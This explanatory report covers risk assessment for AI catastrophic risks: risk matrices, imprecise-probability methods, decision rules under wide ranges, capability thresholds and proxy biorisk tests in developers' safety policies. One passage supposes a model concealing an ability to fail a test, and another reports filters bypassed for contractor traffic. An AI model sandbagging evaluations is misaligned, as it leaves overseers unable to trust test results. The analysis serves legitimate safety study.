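Errors are most serious when severe hazards tend to be rare. For example, suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, a two-by-two matrix divides each scale at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 rates as "medium" because its frequency is high, and its risk is 0.065. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 rates as "low", though its risk is 0.14. Every "medium" hazard in this example has a lower risk than every "low" one, so an assessor would do better by ranking the hazards at random.

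*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. Risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. However, none of the real risks rated "low" was larger than one rated "medium". Such a misranking appeared only when Vatanpour and colleagues added invented hazards that followed the same trend. They concluded that assessors should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not let the ratings determine them.

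The assessor also doesn't know which row to use for the AI hazard, and reporting a range avoids rankings that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose a well-documented hazard of the same severity has a 0.5 percent chance of happening in the same three years. An estimate of 0.9 percent would rank the AI hazard above it, but a range of 0.09 to 4.4 percent doesn't establish which is more likely. A third hazard of the same severity, with a 0.05 percent chance, would rank below the AI hazard even at the low end of the range.

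### Bounds after no events

In the three-year example, the assessor chose the ends of the range by judgement. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which he published in 1996, calculates them from a record of trials, even one with no events. One of his examples is a bag of coloured marbles in unknown proportions. A Dirichlet distribution can represent a person's uncertainty about the proportions, and it has the same effect as adding some imaginary draws to the real ones. If there are *s* imaginary draws, a share *t* of them red, then after *a* reds in *n* real draws the probability that the next marble is red is

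P(red next) = (*a* + *st*) / (*n* + *s*)

A standard Bayesian analysis picks one value of *t*. Walley allowed every value between 0 and 1, which produces a lower and an upper probability:

lower = *a* / (*n* + *s*)  upper = (*a* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*)

Before any trials, the range is 0 to 1. If *s* is 2 and the event has not happened in *n* trials, the range is 0 to 2/(*n* + 2). Ten trials without the event give 0 to 17 percent, and 100 give 0 to 2 percent. Laplace's rule, which gave 1 in 12 after ten trials without the event, also assumes two imaginary trials but counts the event as happening in one of them. Its answer is therefore the midpoint of Walley's range.

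The range narrows to half its initial width after *s* real observations. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) recommends setting *s* to 1 or 2. A much larger value would leave the range too wide to be useful, while a value below 1 would exclude answers that other respectable statistical methods give.

Walley's model also avoids a weakness of Laplace's rule, whose answer depends on how the assessor divides outcomes into categories. The general form of Laplace's rule adds one imaginary draw for each category. After ten failures, an assessor who distinguishes four kinds of failure and one kind of success gets a 1 in 15 chance of success next time, while one who distinguishes one kind of failure and four kinds of success gets 4 in 15. Walley's model with *s* = 2 gives both assessors a range of 0 to 17 percent.

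However, its upper bound can fall too quickly for rare events. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) describes a system with four backup components. Engineers initially believed that at most 0.5 percent of failures would disable all four at once. After 36 failures, none of which disabled more than two components, the model with *s* = 2 cut this upper bound to about 0.02 percent. Troffaes and colleagues considered this far too optimistic and suggested letting *s* range from 1 to 10, which gives an upper bound of about 0.1 percent. They choose the top value by asking engineers how many single-component failures it would take for the engineers to halve their upper probability of a multiple failure.

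Walley's model, like Laplace's rule, assumes that trials are interchangeable. Successive AI models are not, so the failure of ten AI models on the pathogen-design test does not justify a range of 0 to 17 percent for the eleventh. Walley's model treats the chance of success as unknown but fixed, so if the chance is rising, even the upper bound may be too low. Interchangeability is more plausible for repeated attempts by one AI model under the same conditions. A hundred failures would then give a range of 0 to 2 percent for the next attempt, but only for that AI model with those prompts and tools.

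Testers can also fail to draw out a capability that a model has. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) studied the equivalent problem in medicine in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*. They proved that if a test can miss a disease, however rarely, the upper probability in Walley's model stays at 1 no matter how many results are negative. This is because the model's set of distributions includes some that put almost all their probability on everyone being ill, and under these each negative result is taken to be another miss. In an analysis with a single ordinary starting distribution, an error rate of one in a million would make almost no difference.

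### Bands, boxes and ratings of knowledge

Wisakanto and colleagues recommend order-of-magnitude bands because data on novel AI hazards are too scarce to support exact probabilities. Each band spans a factor of ten, however little the assessor knows. To express greater uncertainty, an assessor could enter the lowest and highest bands that seem defensible. According to the framework's website, PRA for AI, the probability estimates are subjective and the ready-made categories may anchor assessors' thinking.

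The framework relates its bands to probability bounds analysis, a family of methods for calculating with ranges. One such method, the probability box, describes an uncertain quantity with two curves, and the true curve could lie anywhere between them. In the three-year example, the chance that the capability has arrived is 10 percent by the start of year 1, 30 percent by year 2 and 50 percent by year 3. An assessor who thought these figures might be ten times too high could draw a second curve through 1, 3 and 5 percent. With a yearly attack risk of 0.1 to 5 percent, the three-year total now ranges from about 0.009 to 4.4 percent and spans four bands.

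These methods also work when the assessor does not know how events are related. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the capability arrives within three years and a 10 percent chance that some group tries to cause an epidemic in that time. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 5 percent. If their relationship is unknown, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent.

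Other fields report likelihood and the quality of the evidence separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, has a scale for each. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges. "Very likely" means 90 to 100 percent, and "unlikely" means 0 to 33 percent. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects how good and how consistent the evidence is. The IPCC generally reserves likelihood terms for findings in which it has high confidence, so it would probably not assign one to the pathogen hazard. Its likelihood scale would also need finer divisions for catastrophes, because the lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1 percent. That range includes every row except the top one in the part of the AI matrix shown earlier.

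The risk scientists Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed rating the strength of the knowledge behind a probability. Knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, plenty of reliable data exist, experts agree and people understand the phenomena well. It is weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails. The missing data alone would make the knowledge behind the pathogen estimate weak.

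An assessor has reason to report both a range and a strength-of-knowledge rating. The range shows how far off the estimate could be, while the rating shows why it is uncertain. The width of the range is not a reliable guide to the amount of evidence. If two equally trustworthy experts contradict each other, the assessor has more evidence than before but may still have a wide range.

### Evidence that leaves a range unchanged or widens it

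Philosophers have found cases in which ranges respond oddly to evidence. One problem is belief inertia, which means that someone who starts with a range of 0 to 1 may never be able to narrow it. Let *p* be a committee member's probability that a model has the dangerous capability, and suppose that a test misses the capability one time in ten and never gives a false alarm. After the model fails the test, the member's probability becomes

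0.1*p* / (0.1*p* + 1 − *p*)

The answer is 0 if *p* is 0 and 1 if *p* is 1. Members with a *p* between 0 and 1 lower their probabilities, but the committee's probabilities still cover everything from 0 to 1.

Walley accepted this result. In his view, someone who begins in complete ignorance should not expect useful conclusions, but a range almost as wide as 0 to 1 can lead to reasonable ones. In the test example, an upper probability of 99 percent falls to 91 percent after one test fails to find the capability, 50 percent after two and 9 percent after three. This assumes that the tests miss the capability independently. If all the testers used the same weak prompts, three tests might be little better than one.

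Starting at 99 percent rather than 99.9 needs a justification. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the dilemma this creates for people who adopted ranges so that their beliefs would reflect only the evidence. Either evidence cannot narrow their range, or they must exclude extreme opinions that no evidence has ruled out. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is general. The philosopher Susanna Rinard replies that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal changes the updating rule so that the committee drops members who considered the actual evidence extremely improbable. Seamus Bradley, who also discusses inertia, argues that some imprecise models still meet reasonable standards for learning and consistency better than single probabilities do.

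The opposite problem is dilation, in which evidence makes a range wider. The philosopher Roger White gives an example with a fair coin and a statement you know nothing about. Someone who knows whether the statement is true writes "true" and "false" on the two sides, with the correct word on the heads side, and covers the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads. The coin lands with "true" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your probability of heads goes from exactly one half to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if "false" had landed facing up, so you could have known in advance that looking at the coin would widen your range.

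White considers this a sign that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities. It also weakens a theorem I. J. Good proved in 1967 for single probabilities, roughly that free information has positive expected value. Defenders reply that each committee member reasons correctly, since a member who thinks the statement is probably true should treat "true" as evidence of heads. The members initially agreed about the coin but not about the statement, and the toss connected the two questions.

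Something similar could happen in AI testing. If a model fails a test, the result is reassuring if the model was trying and worrying if it was concealing an ability. An assessor who has no idea which is true may reasonably be less certain after the test than before.

### Choosing when the range is wide

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise probabilities permit foolish choices. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, and someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The expected value of each bet could be anything from −$10 to $15, so refusing either one seems permissible. But anyone who refuses both gives up a certain gain of $5.

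Elga claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, found that one type of rule does forbid it, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele pointed out that the same type of rule leads to counterintuitive choices in other cases, and argued that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets.

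A more practical objection is that a range may not settle what to do. In an invented example, a developer must decide how to release a model. If anyone can use it, the chance *p* of a successful attack is between 0.09 and 4.4 percent. Limiting access to vetted users would reduce the chance to a quarter of *p*, and a small trial would reduce it to a tenth of *p*. A successful attack would do 10,000 units of harm, on a scale where open release brings 100 units of benefit.

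| Option | Benefit | Chance of attack | Expected value at *p* = 0.09% | Expected value at *p* = 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | *p* | 91 | −340 |
| Vetted users only | 50 | *p*/4 | 48 | −60 |
| Small trial | 10 | *p*/10 | 9 | −34 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Here that option is not releasing, which has an expected value of 0. The rule is cautious, but it uses only the worst end of each range, so a developer who followed it could rule out almost any release by adding a more pessimistic committee member.

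The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst values. With a 30 percent weight on the worst value, open release scores −38, vetted access 15, the small trial −4 and no release 0, so the developer would choose vetted access. The developer would choose open release with a 10 percent weight and no release with a 50 percent weight. The weight reflects how cautious the developer wants to be, and evidence about attacks cannot determine it.

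E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. Open release is best if *p* is below about 0.67 percent, vetted access is best from there to 2 percent, and no release is best above 2 percent, so the rule permits all three. It excludes the small trial, which is not the best option at any value of *p*. Comparing the options two at a time would not have excluded the small trial, because it does better than no release when *p* is low and better than vetted access when *p* is high.

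E-admissibility leaves the developer with three options, while a single estimate of 0.9 percent would have made vetted access the best choice. But that recommendation depends on the estimate being right to within a factor of about two, since no release becomes the better choice if *p* exceeds 2 percent. The range also shows which evidence would help. The developer only needs to know whether the attack risk is below 0.67 percent, above 2 percent or in between.

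The exact ends of the range often matter less than they seem to. Lowering the upper end from 4.4 to 3 percent would not change the result of any of the three rules, given a 30 percent weight in Hurwicz's. But lowering it to 1.9 percent would make vetted access the maximin choice, and "no release" would no longer be E-admissible.

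## Setting thresholds instead of estimating when a capability will arrive

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a developer's next model will be able to design a new pathogen, while a worried colleague puts the chance at 60 percent. They may still agree about what the developer should do if the model can. An if-then commitment builds on that agreement. The developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of capability.

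In an invented example, a model with the capability creates a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack if anyone can use it freely, and a 0.2 percent chance if it has safeguards. An attack does 10,000 units of harm. The safeguards themselves do 30 units of harm a year, mostly by blocking legitimate research. If the model has the capability, they prevent (1% − 0.2%) × 10,000 = 80 units of expected harm a year, which is more than they do. If the developer had to decide without testing the model, the sceptic, who sees a 5 percent chance that it has the capability, would expect the safeguards to prevent 5% × 80 = 4 units a year. The colleague, who sees a 60 percent chance, would expect them to prevent 60% × 80 = 48, so only the colleague would want them. But both can support a promise to add the safeguards if tests find the capability.

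Holden Karnofsky made the case for such commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one of his examples, the developer of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that help. Anthropic had already adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider severe risks intolerable without adequate safeguards.

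### From a threat model to safeguards

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The known-weapons threshold covers help with existing weapons for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The novel-weapons threshold covers help with new and potentially worse weapons, so it is the one relevant to the pathogen example.

A developer starts with a threat model of who might cause harm and how. For novel weapons, the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes moderately resourced groups, such as teams with expert support, that make and use a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. An AI model would give them roughly the help that a team of world-class experts would. The developer then chooses a capability threshold based on the threat model. In February, Anthropic's was the ability to "significantly help"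 such groups.

Nobody can test this by letting a team build a weapon, so developers use proxy tests, which measure related but safer abilities. Anthropic reported these results, among others, for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time:

| Proxy test | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creative engineering of harmless biological agents | 0.603 | 0.14 for people with PhDs |
| Difficult problems in analysing biological data | 0.615 | 0.573 for people |
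| Six computational tasks involving pathogens | Passed the lower threshold on all six | Passed the upper threshold on three |
| PhD-level experts work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus | 5.6 critical failures on average | At least 1.8 needed for a rule-out |

A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below a capability threshold. Failing to rule out a threshold does not show that the model has crossed it, but a developer may add safeguards anyway, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

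Claude Opus 4.6 outscored people on some of the proxies, but Anthropic judged it to be below the novel-weapons threshold. The virus trial and two days of conversations with experts supported this judgement. The experts found the model useful for summarising literature and generating many ideas quickly, but it did not consistently produce new biological insights and was poor at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic called the creative-engineering test a weak signal because nobody knew what score would correspond to the threshold. It also acknowledged that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most.

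Many proxy tests are question sets graded automatically. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that these made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Their scores are easy to compare across companies and over time. But once models get nearly every question right, the test is saturated. It can't measure further progress or be used to rule out a dangerous capability, so developers come to depend on trials and interviews with experts, which are slower and more subjective.

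In February, Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to every use of its models that could contribute to a novel weapon, so its argument for low risk relied on the limits of the models' capabilities. Broader filters would also obstruct useful life sciences research, and the company was unsure whether reducing the risk to a very low level would justify that loss to society.

Safeguards can also fail after a developer installs them. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's blog post about the August edition, describes how some contractor traffic bypassed Anthropic's biological filters for almost a year because it was labeled "internal use". The lapse involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

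### Where likelihood enters the developers' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's thresholds and requires regular risk reports. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic, OpenAI (in its Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (in its Frontier Safety Framework) all define thresholds mainly by what a model can do, but they consider likelihood at different points.

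| Framework | Threshold for serious weapons help | Where likelihood enters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The model can stand in for scarce specialists in developing novel weapons | In the overall risk ratings, which appear in separate reports |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without people | In the choice of hazards to track, which must have a plausible path to severe harm, and in judging whether safeguards reduce the risk enough |
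| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | In the threshold itself, because expected harm is probability times severity |

None of these thresholds includes a numerical probability. Google DeepMind's definition comes closest, but it relies on expected harm, which testers cannot observe. They have to estimate how many people would try to misuse a model and how often those people would succeed. OpenAI requires only a plausible path to severe harm, which is easier to establish but doesn't distinguish a 1 in 10 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

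### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

In other industries, regulators often set limits on risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if its risk of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below 1 in a million a year.

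Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first choose how much risk to accept. Analysts would then model how an AI capability could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which the risk exceeds that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, so testers would only have to measure capabilities. Analysts could also use the same model to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit.

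Suppose the limit is an added 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic, and analysts produce these invented estimates:

| What the model can do | Added yearly chance without safeguards | With safeguards that prevent 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise published research | 0.1 in 10,000 | 0.01 in 10,000 |
| Correct a trained team's plans | 0.6 in 10,000 | 0.06 in 10,000 |
| Replace a leading specialist | 5 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 |

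The capability threshold belongs at the bottom row, where the safeguards become necessary and are sufficient. Setting it there didn't require estimating when a model would reach it, but the threshold is only as reliable as the estimates of misuse behind it. If those estimates are all ten times too low, a model that can correct a team's plans already adds 6 in 10,000 and needs the safeguards, and the safeguards would no longer be enough for a model that can replace a specialist.

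For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They expect explicit limits to make it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the results, but the limits could also give a company a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Someone also has to decide how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

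### What "low" and "very low" mean

In February, Anthropic assessed the risk of a catastrophe from a novel weapon without using a numerical limit. It reasoned that such a catastrophe would require three events: a well-resourced attempt to design the weapon, success in developing it, and its deliberate or accidental release. It considered each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". Anthropic attributed its overall rating, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", to the limited capabilities of its models. The rating covered both the risk that its models added to those of other developers and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

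The same report rated the risk from automated research and development as "very low", and the risks from known weapons and from sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible". These ratings rank the risks without showing how much they differ. Anthropic's ratings have no published numerical meaning, whereas the IPCC's likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability. Anthropic's ratings also combine likelihood with severity, so "low" could describe a tiny chance of an enormous death toll or a larger chance of a smaller one. Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators in other industries very rarely use verbal risk thresholds.

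By August, Anthropic had estimated probabilities for the three steps. thezvi reports them as a 1 to 10 percent chance that each potential attacker makes an attempt, a 1 to 10 percent chance that each attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that a finished weapon is released. Multiplying these gives a probability per decade of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for one attacker, and about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 for ten. The range for ten attackers matches the lowest and highest overall estimates in thezvi's account. Converted to annual probabilities, it spans four bands of the likelihood scale that Wisakanto and colleagues propose. For a disaster with at least 3.5 million deaths, their matrix could give a rating from 5 to 7.

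In August, Anthropic described biological risk as low but not negligible. thezvi found that reasonable for the time being but objected to how the company reached it. One objection is that the first step, an attempt to make something worse than COVID-19, may not be unlikely. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can have such a programme without making such an attempt, but for those states a 1 percent chance of an attempt looks hard to defend. thezvi also points out that accidental releases have happened before and that the chance of success must depend on how much AI helps. The number of attempts probably depends on that too, so multiplying separate estimates could understate the risk.

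The top of the range is also a large risk by Anthropic's comparison. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company estimates that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A 0.2 percent yearly chance of an event ten times as damaging would double that expected damage.

A rating can also be right when the argument for it is weak. In May 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's "very low" rating for the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automated research in any field. METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support the rating. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had shown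 how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it.

METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating given only the evidence in the report. It accepted the rating because its own tests had since indicated that the model could not automate research in important fields, and because nobody had publicly reported it doing so. According to thezvi, Anthropic rated this risk "low" in August, with less confidence than before. In its chapter on chemical and biological weapons, the company also retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low". The ratings have no numerical definitions, so outsiders cannot tell how much higher the revised estimate was.

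### Rewriting the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic changed the wording of the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026. A model now reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was the first after the change.

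Anthropic explains the threshold with a hypothetical team that has millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading programmes. The threshold applies if the model would let this team design and deploy a weapon when, with only the AI models of 2023, for example, it would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Keeping this comparison fixed prevents the threshold from rising with each new model.

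The new wording covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one required far greater damage. But the new wording requires much more of the model. A model may "significantly help" an expert team by making it far faster, without replacing any of its specialists.

In August, Anthropic said that its models might give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the February wording, Anthropic would at least have found it difficult to rule out that such models met the threshold.

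Anthropic (2026) said only that it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a reasonable case for it. Almost any capable research assistant helps a research team, and the experts in February already thought that Claude Opus 4.6 increased the speed and breadth of their work. If "significantly help" includes ordinary productivity gains, the old wording might require restrictions on biology research without identifying the models that make new weapons feasible. The new wording at least describes a team, a task and a comparison.

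thezvi accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about excluding others. A group might be stuck on a single problem, for example, and need only a little help to get past it. The blogger also has a broader objection to changing thresholds as models approach them. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, thezvi expects any leading developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. In the opposite case, where a model seems dangerous but technically falls short, thezvi expects the developer to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. This flexibility may lead to sensible decisions, but it removes much of the reason for agreeing on them in advance. thezvi does not want thresholds to be permanent, since developers that could never relax a rule would avoid strict ones, but thinks changing them should be harder, especially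 when a decision is pending.

Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for it propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. According to The Next Web, the trust had not requested one for the August report.

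Anthropic has also weakened the "then" half of its commitments. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delaying its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures, though it remains free to pause at other times. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of its author's personal views, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making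 important decisions.

### Forecasts that thresholds still need

The sceptic and the worried colleague can agree on a threshold and still disagree about whether a model has reached it. Suppose a test misses the capability one time in ten and never gives a false alarm, and the model fails it. By the formula in the previous section, the sceptic's probability that the model has the capability falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, and the colleague's falls from 60 percent to about 13 percent. If ruling out the capability requires a probability below 1 percent, only the sceptic can rule it out. The colleague would need the model to fail three such tests in total, provided that the tests miss the capability independently.

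So whoever interprets the tests still has to estimate a probability, even though the if-then commitment seemed to make that unnecessary. The estimate matters less if the tests are very sensitive and more if they are saturated or only loosely related to the threat. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that confidently ruling out the threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

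Developers also need time to prepare safeguards. Suppose a developer starts work when an early test raises an alarm, and the work takes nine months. If the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the 24 months after the alarm, there is a 9 in 24 chance, or about 38 percent, that it will arrive before the safeguards are ready. In that case, the developer will have to hold the model back for four and a half months on average to keep its promise. The commitment prevents a bad forecast from creating a danger only if the developer accepts this delay.

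An earlier alarm reduces this problem, but deciding how early requires forecasting how quickly models will improve. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the threshold. The company removed the fixed figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations could not support confident predictions of the right buffer size. The revised policy instead called for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's capabilities.

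The European Union's code of practice requires providers that sign its safety chapter, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have done, to forecast when more dangerous capabilities will arrive, even if they use thresholds to decide how to respond. Signatories normally define risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, though providers may also use risk estimates, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Providers must also estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and may draw on surveys and joint forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

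## Assuming the capability is present

A developer that sets thresholds can act as if a model has a dangerous capability when tests neither find the capability nor rule it out. In the three-factor product, the assessor sets P(capability) to 1, so the likelihood depends only on how likely people are to misuse the capability and how likely they are to succeed. The argument for this is that a guess about P(capability) should not be enough to make a catastrophe look unlikely.

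In the three-year example, the capability had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and the total risk was 0.9 percent. If the assessor assumes that the capability exists from the start, attackers have three full years to use it, and the total rises to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent. That is one band higher on the likelihood scale from Wisakanto and colleagues. The assumption adds more when the capability is less likely to arrive:

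| Chance of arrival at the start of years 1, 2 and 3 | Three-year risk using these chances | Three-year risk if the capability is present now | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 20% | 0.9% | 3% | 3 |
| 1%, 2%, 2% | 0.09% | 3% | 33 |
| 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% | 0.009% | 3% | 330 |

Assuming the capability is present does not reduce uncertainty about misuse. If the yearly attack risk could be from 0.1 to 5 percent, the three-year total ranges from 0.3 to 14 percent. The top of that range is almost 50 times the bottom, as it was when the assessor used the arrival dates.

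### How safety standards treat software failure

Engineers faced a similar problem with software. They can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but a program fails because of mistakes in its design, and nobody knows how many remain. The international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, was first published as IEC's *Medical device software* (2006). The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, quotes the standard's rule that if a hazard could result from software not working as specified, the probability of such a malfunction "shall be assumed to be 100%".

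The rule was meant only for sorting software into safety classes. Manufacturers choose a class according to how much harm the software could do, and a higher class requires more development and checking work. A member of the German standards committee, quoted by the Johner Institute, explained that the 100 percent figure was for choosing the class, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) revised the classification to take more account of risk. It still has manufacturers assume a probability of 100 percent, but explicitly limits that assumption to classification.

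An assessor who assumes that software fails can still estimate how likely the failure is to harm a patient. According to Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications*, one of the field's most common misunderstandings is that assuming failure means assuming harm. If a program displays the wrong drug, a nurse may notice, or the patient may tolerate the drug. Similarly, an assessor who assumes that an AI model can design a pathogen can still estimate how likely it is that someone would release it.

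Under ISO 14971, manufacturers judge a risk by its severity when they cannot estimate its probability, whether or not the risk involves software. Guidance in the 2007 edition gave software failure, sabotage and poorly understood new hazards as examples. For serious hazards, it recommended assuming a reasonable worst-case probability, which could sometimes be 1.

The US military standard leaves probability out of this part of the assessment. The original 2012 edition of *MIL-STD-882E* says that the probability of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. (The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).) Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible accident with how much control the software has over the hardware. This gives an index from 1 to 5 that determines how thoroughly they must examine the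 software.

If software could cause a catastrophic accident and nobody would have time to intervene, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If the software only gives an operator information, and the operator need not act on it to avoid an accident, engineers can omit the design and code analysis. The standard specifies that the index used to set these requirements is not an assessment of risk.

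Setting a probability to 1 can also show how well the other protections work. A 2018 conference talk published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, did this with fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into an accident. The analyst assumes that the software always fails and recalculates the chance of the accident. If the accident also requires an independent mechanical lock to fail, which happens once in 100,000 uses, the chance is 1 in 100,000, whereas without the lock the accident would be certain.

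These precedents support assuming the worst when deciding how much care to take, but they offer less support for setting the likelihood at 100 percent. Nearly all complex software has defects, so assuming a failure is only a moderate exaggeration, whereas an AI model may have no ability to design a pathogen. The military measure of control also suits misuse poorly, because a model that advises a terrorist controls no hardware, yet its advice could make the attack possible.

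### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied a version of this approach when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold later became the known-weapons threshold. The Claude 4 system card, a report on the models' testing, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

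| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that the risk would be acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4's ratio was below both levels, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic considered the ratio too close to 2.8 to rule out the capability.

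The small groups and wide margins support that caution. If the margins describe uncertainty about the averages, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). With the control group averaging 25 percent, the trial also could not have shown a ratio of 5, because even a perfect score in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4.

Other tests of Claude Opus 4 gave mixed results:

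| Test | Result | Anthropic's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.83 and 0.72 | Below 0.5 rules the capability out, and above 0.8 indicates it |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | Concern at 27 of 33 |
| Designing viral DNA that evades screening | Met some requirements but never all of them | Concern if a complete design succeeds for one pathogen |
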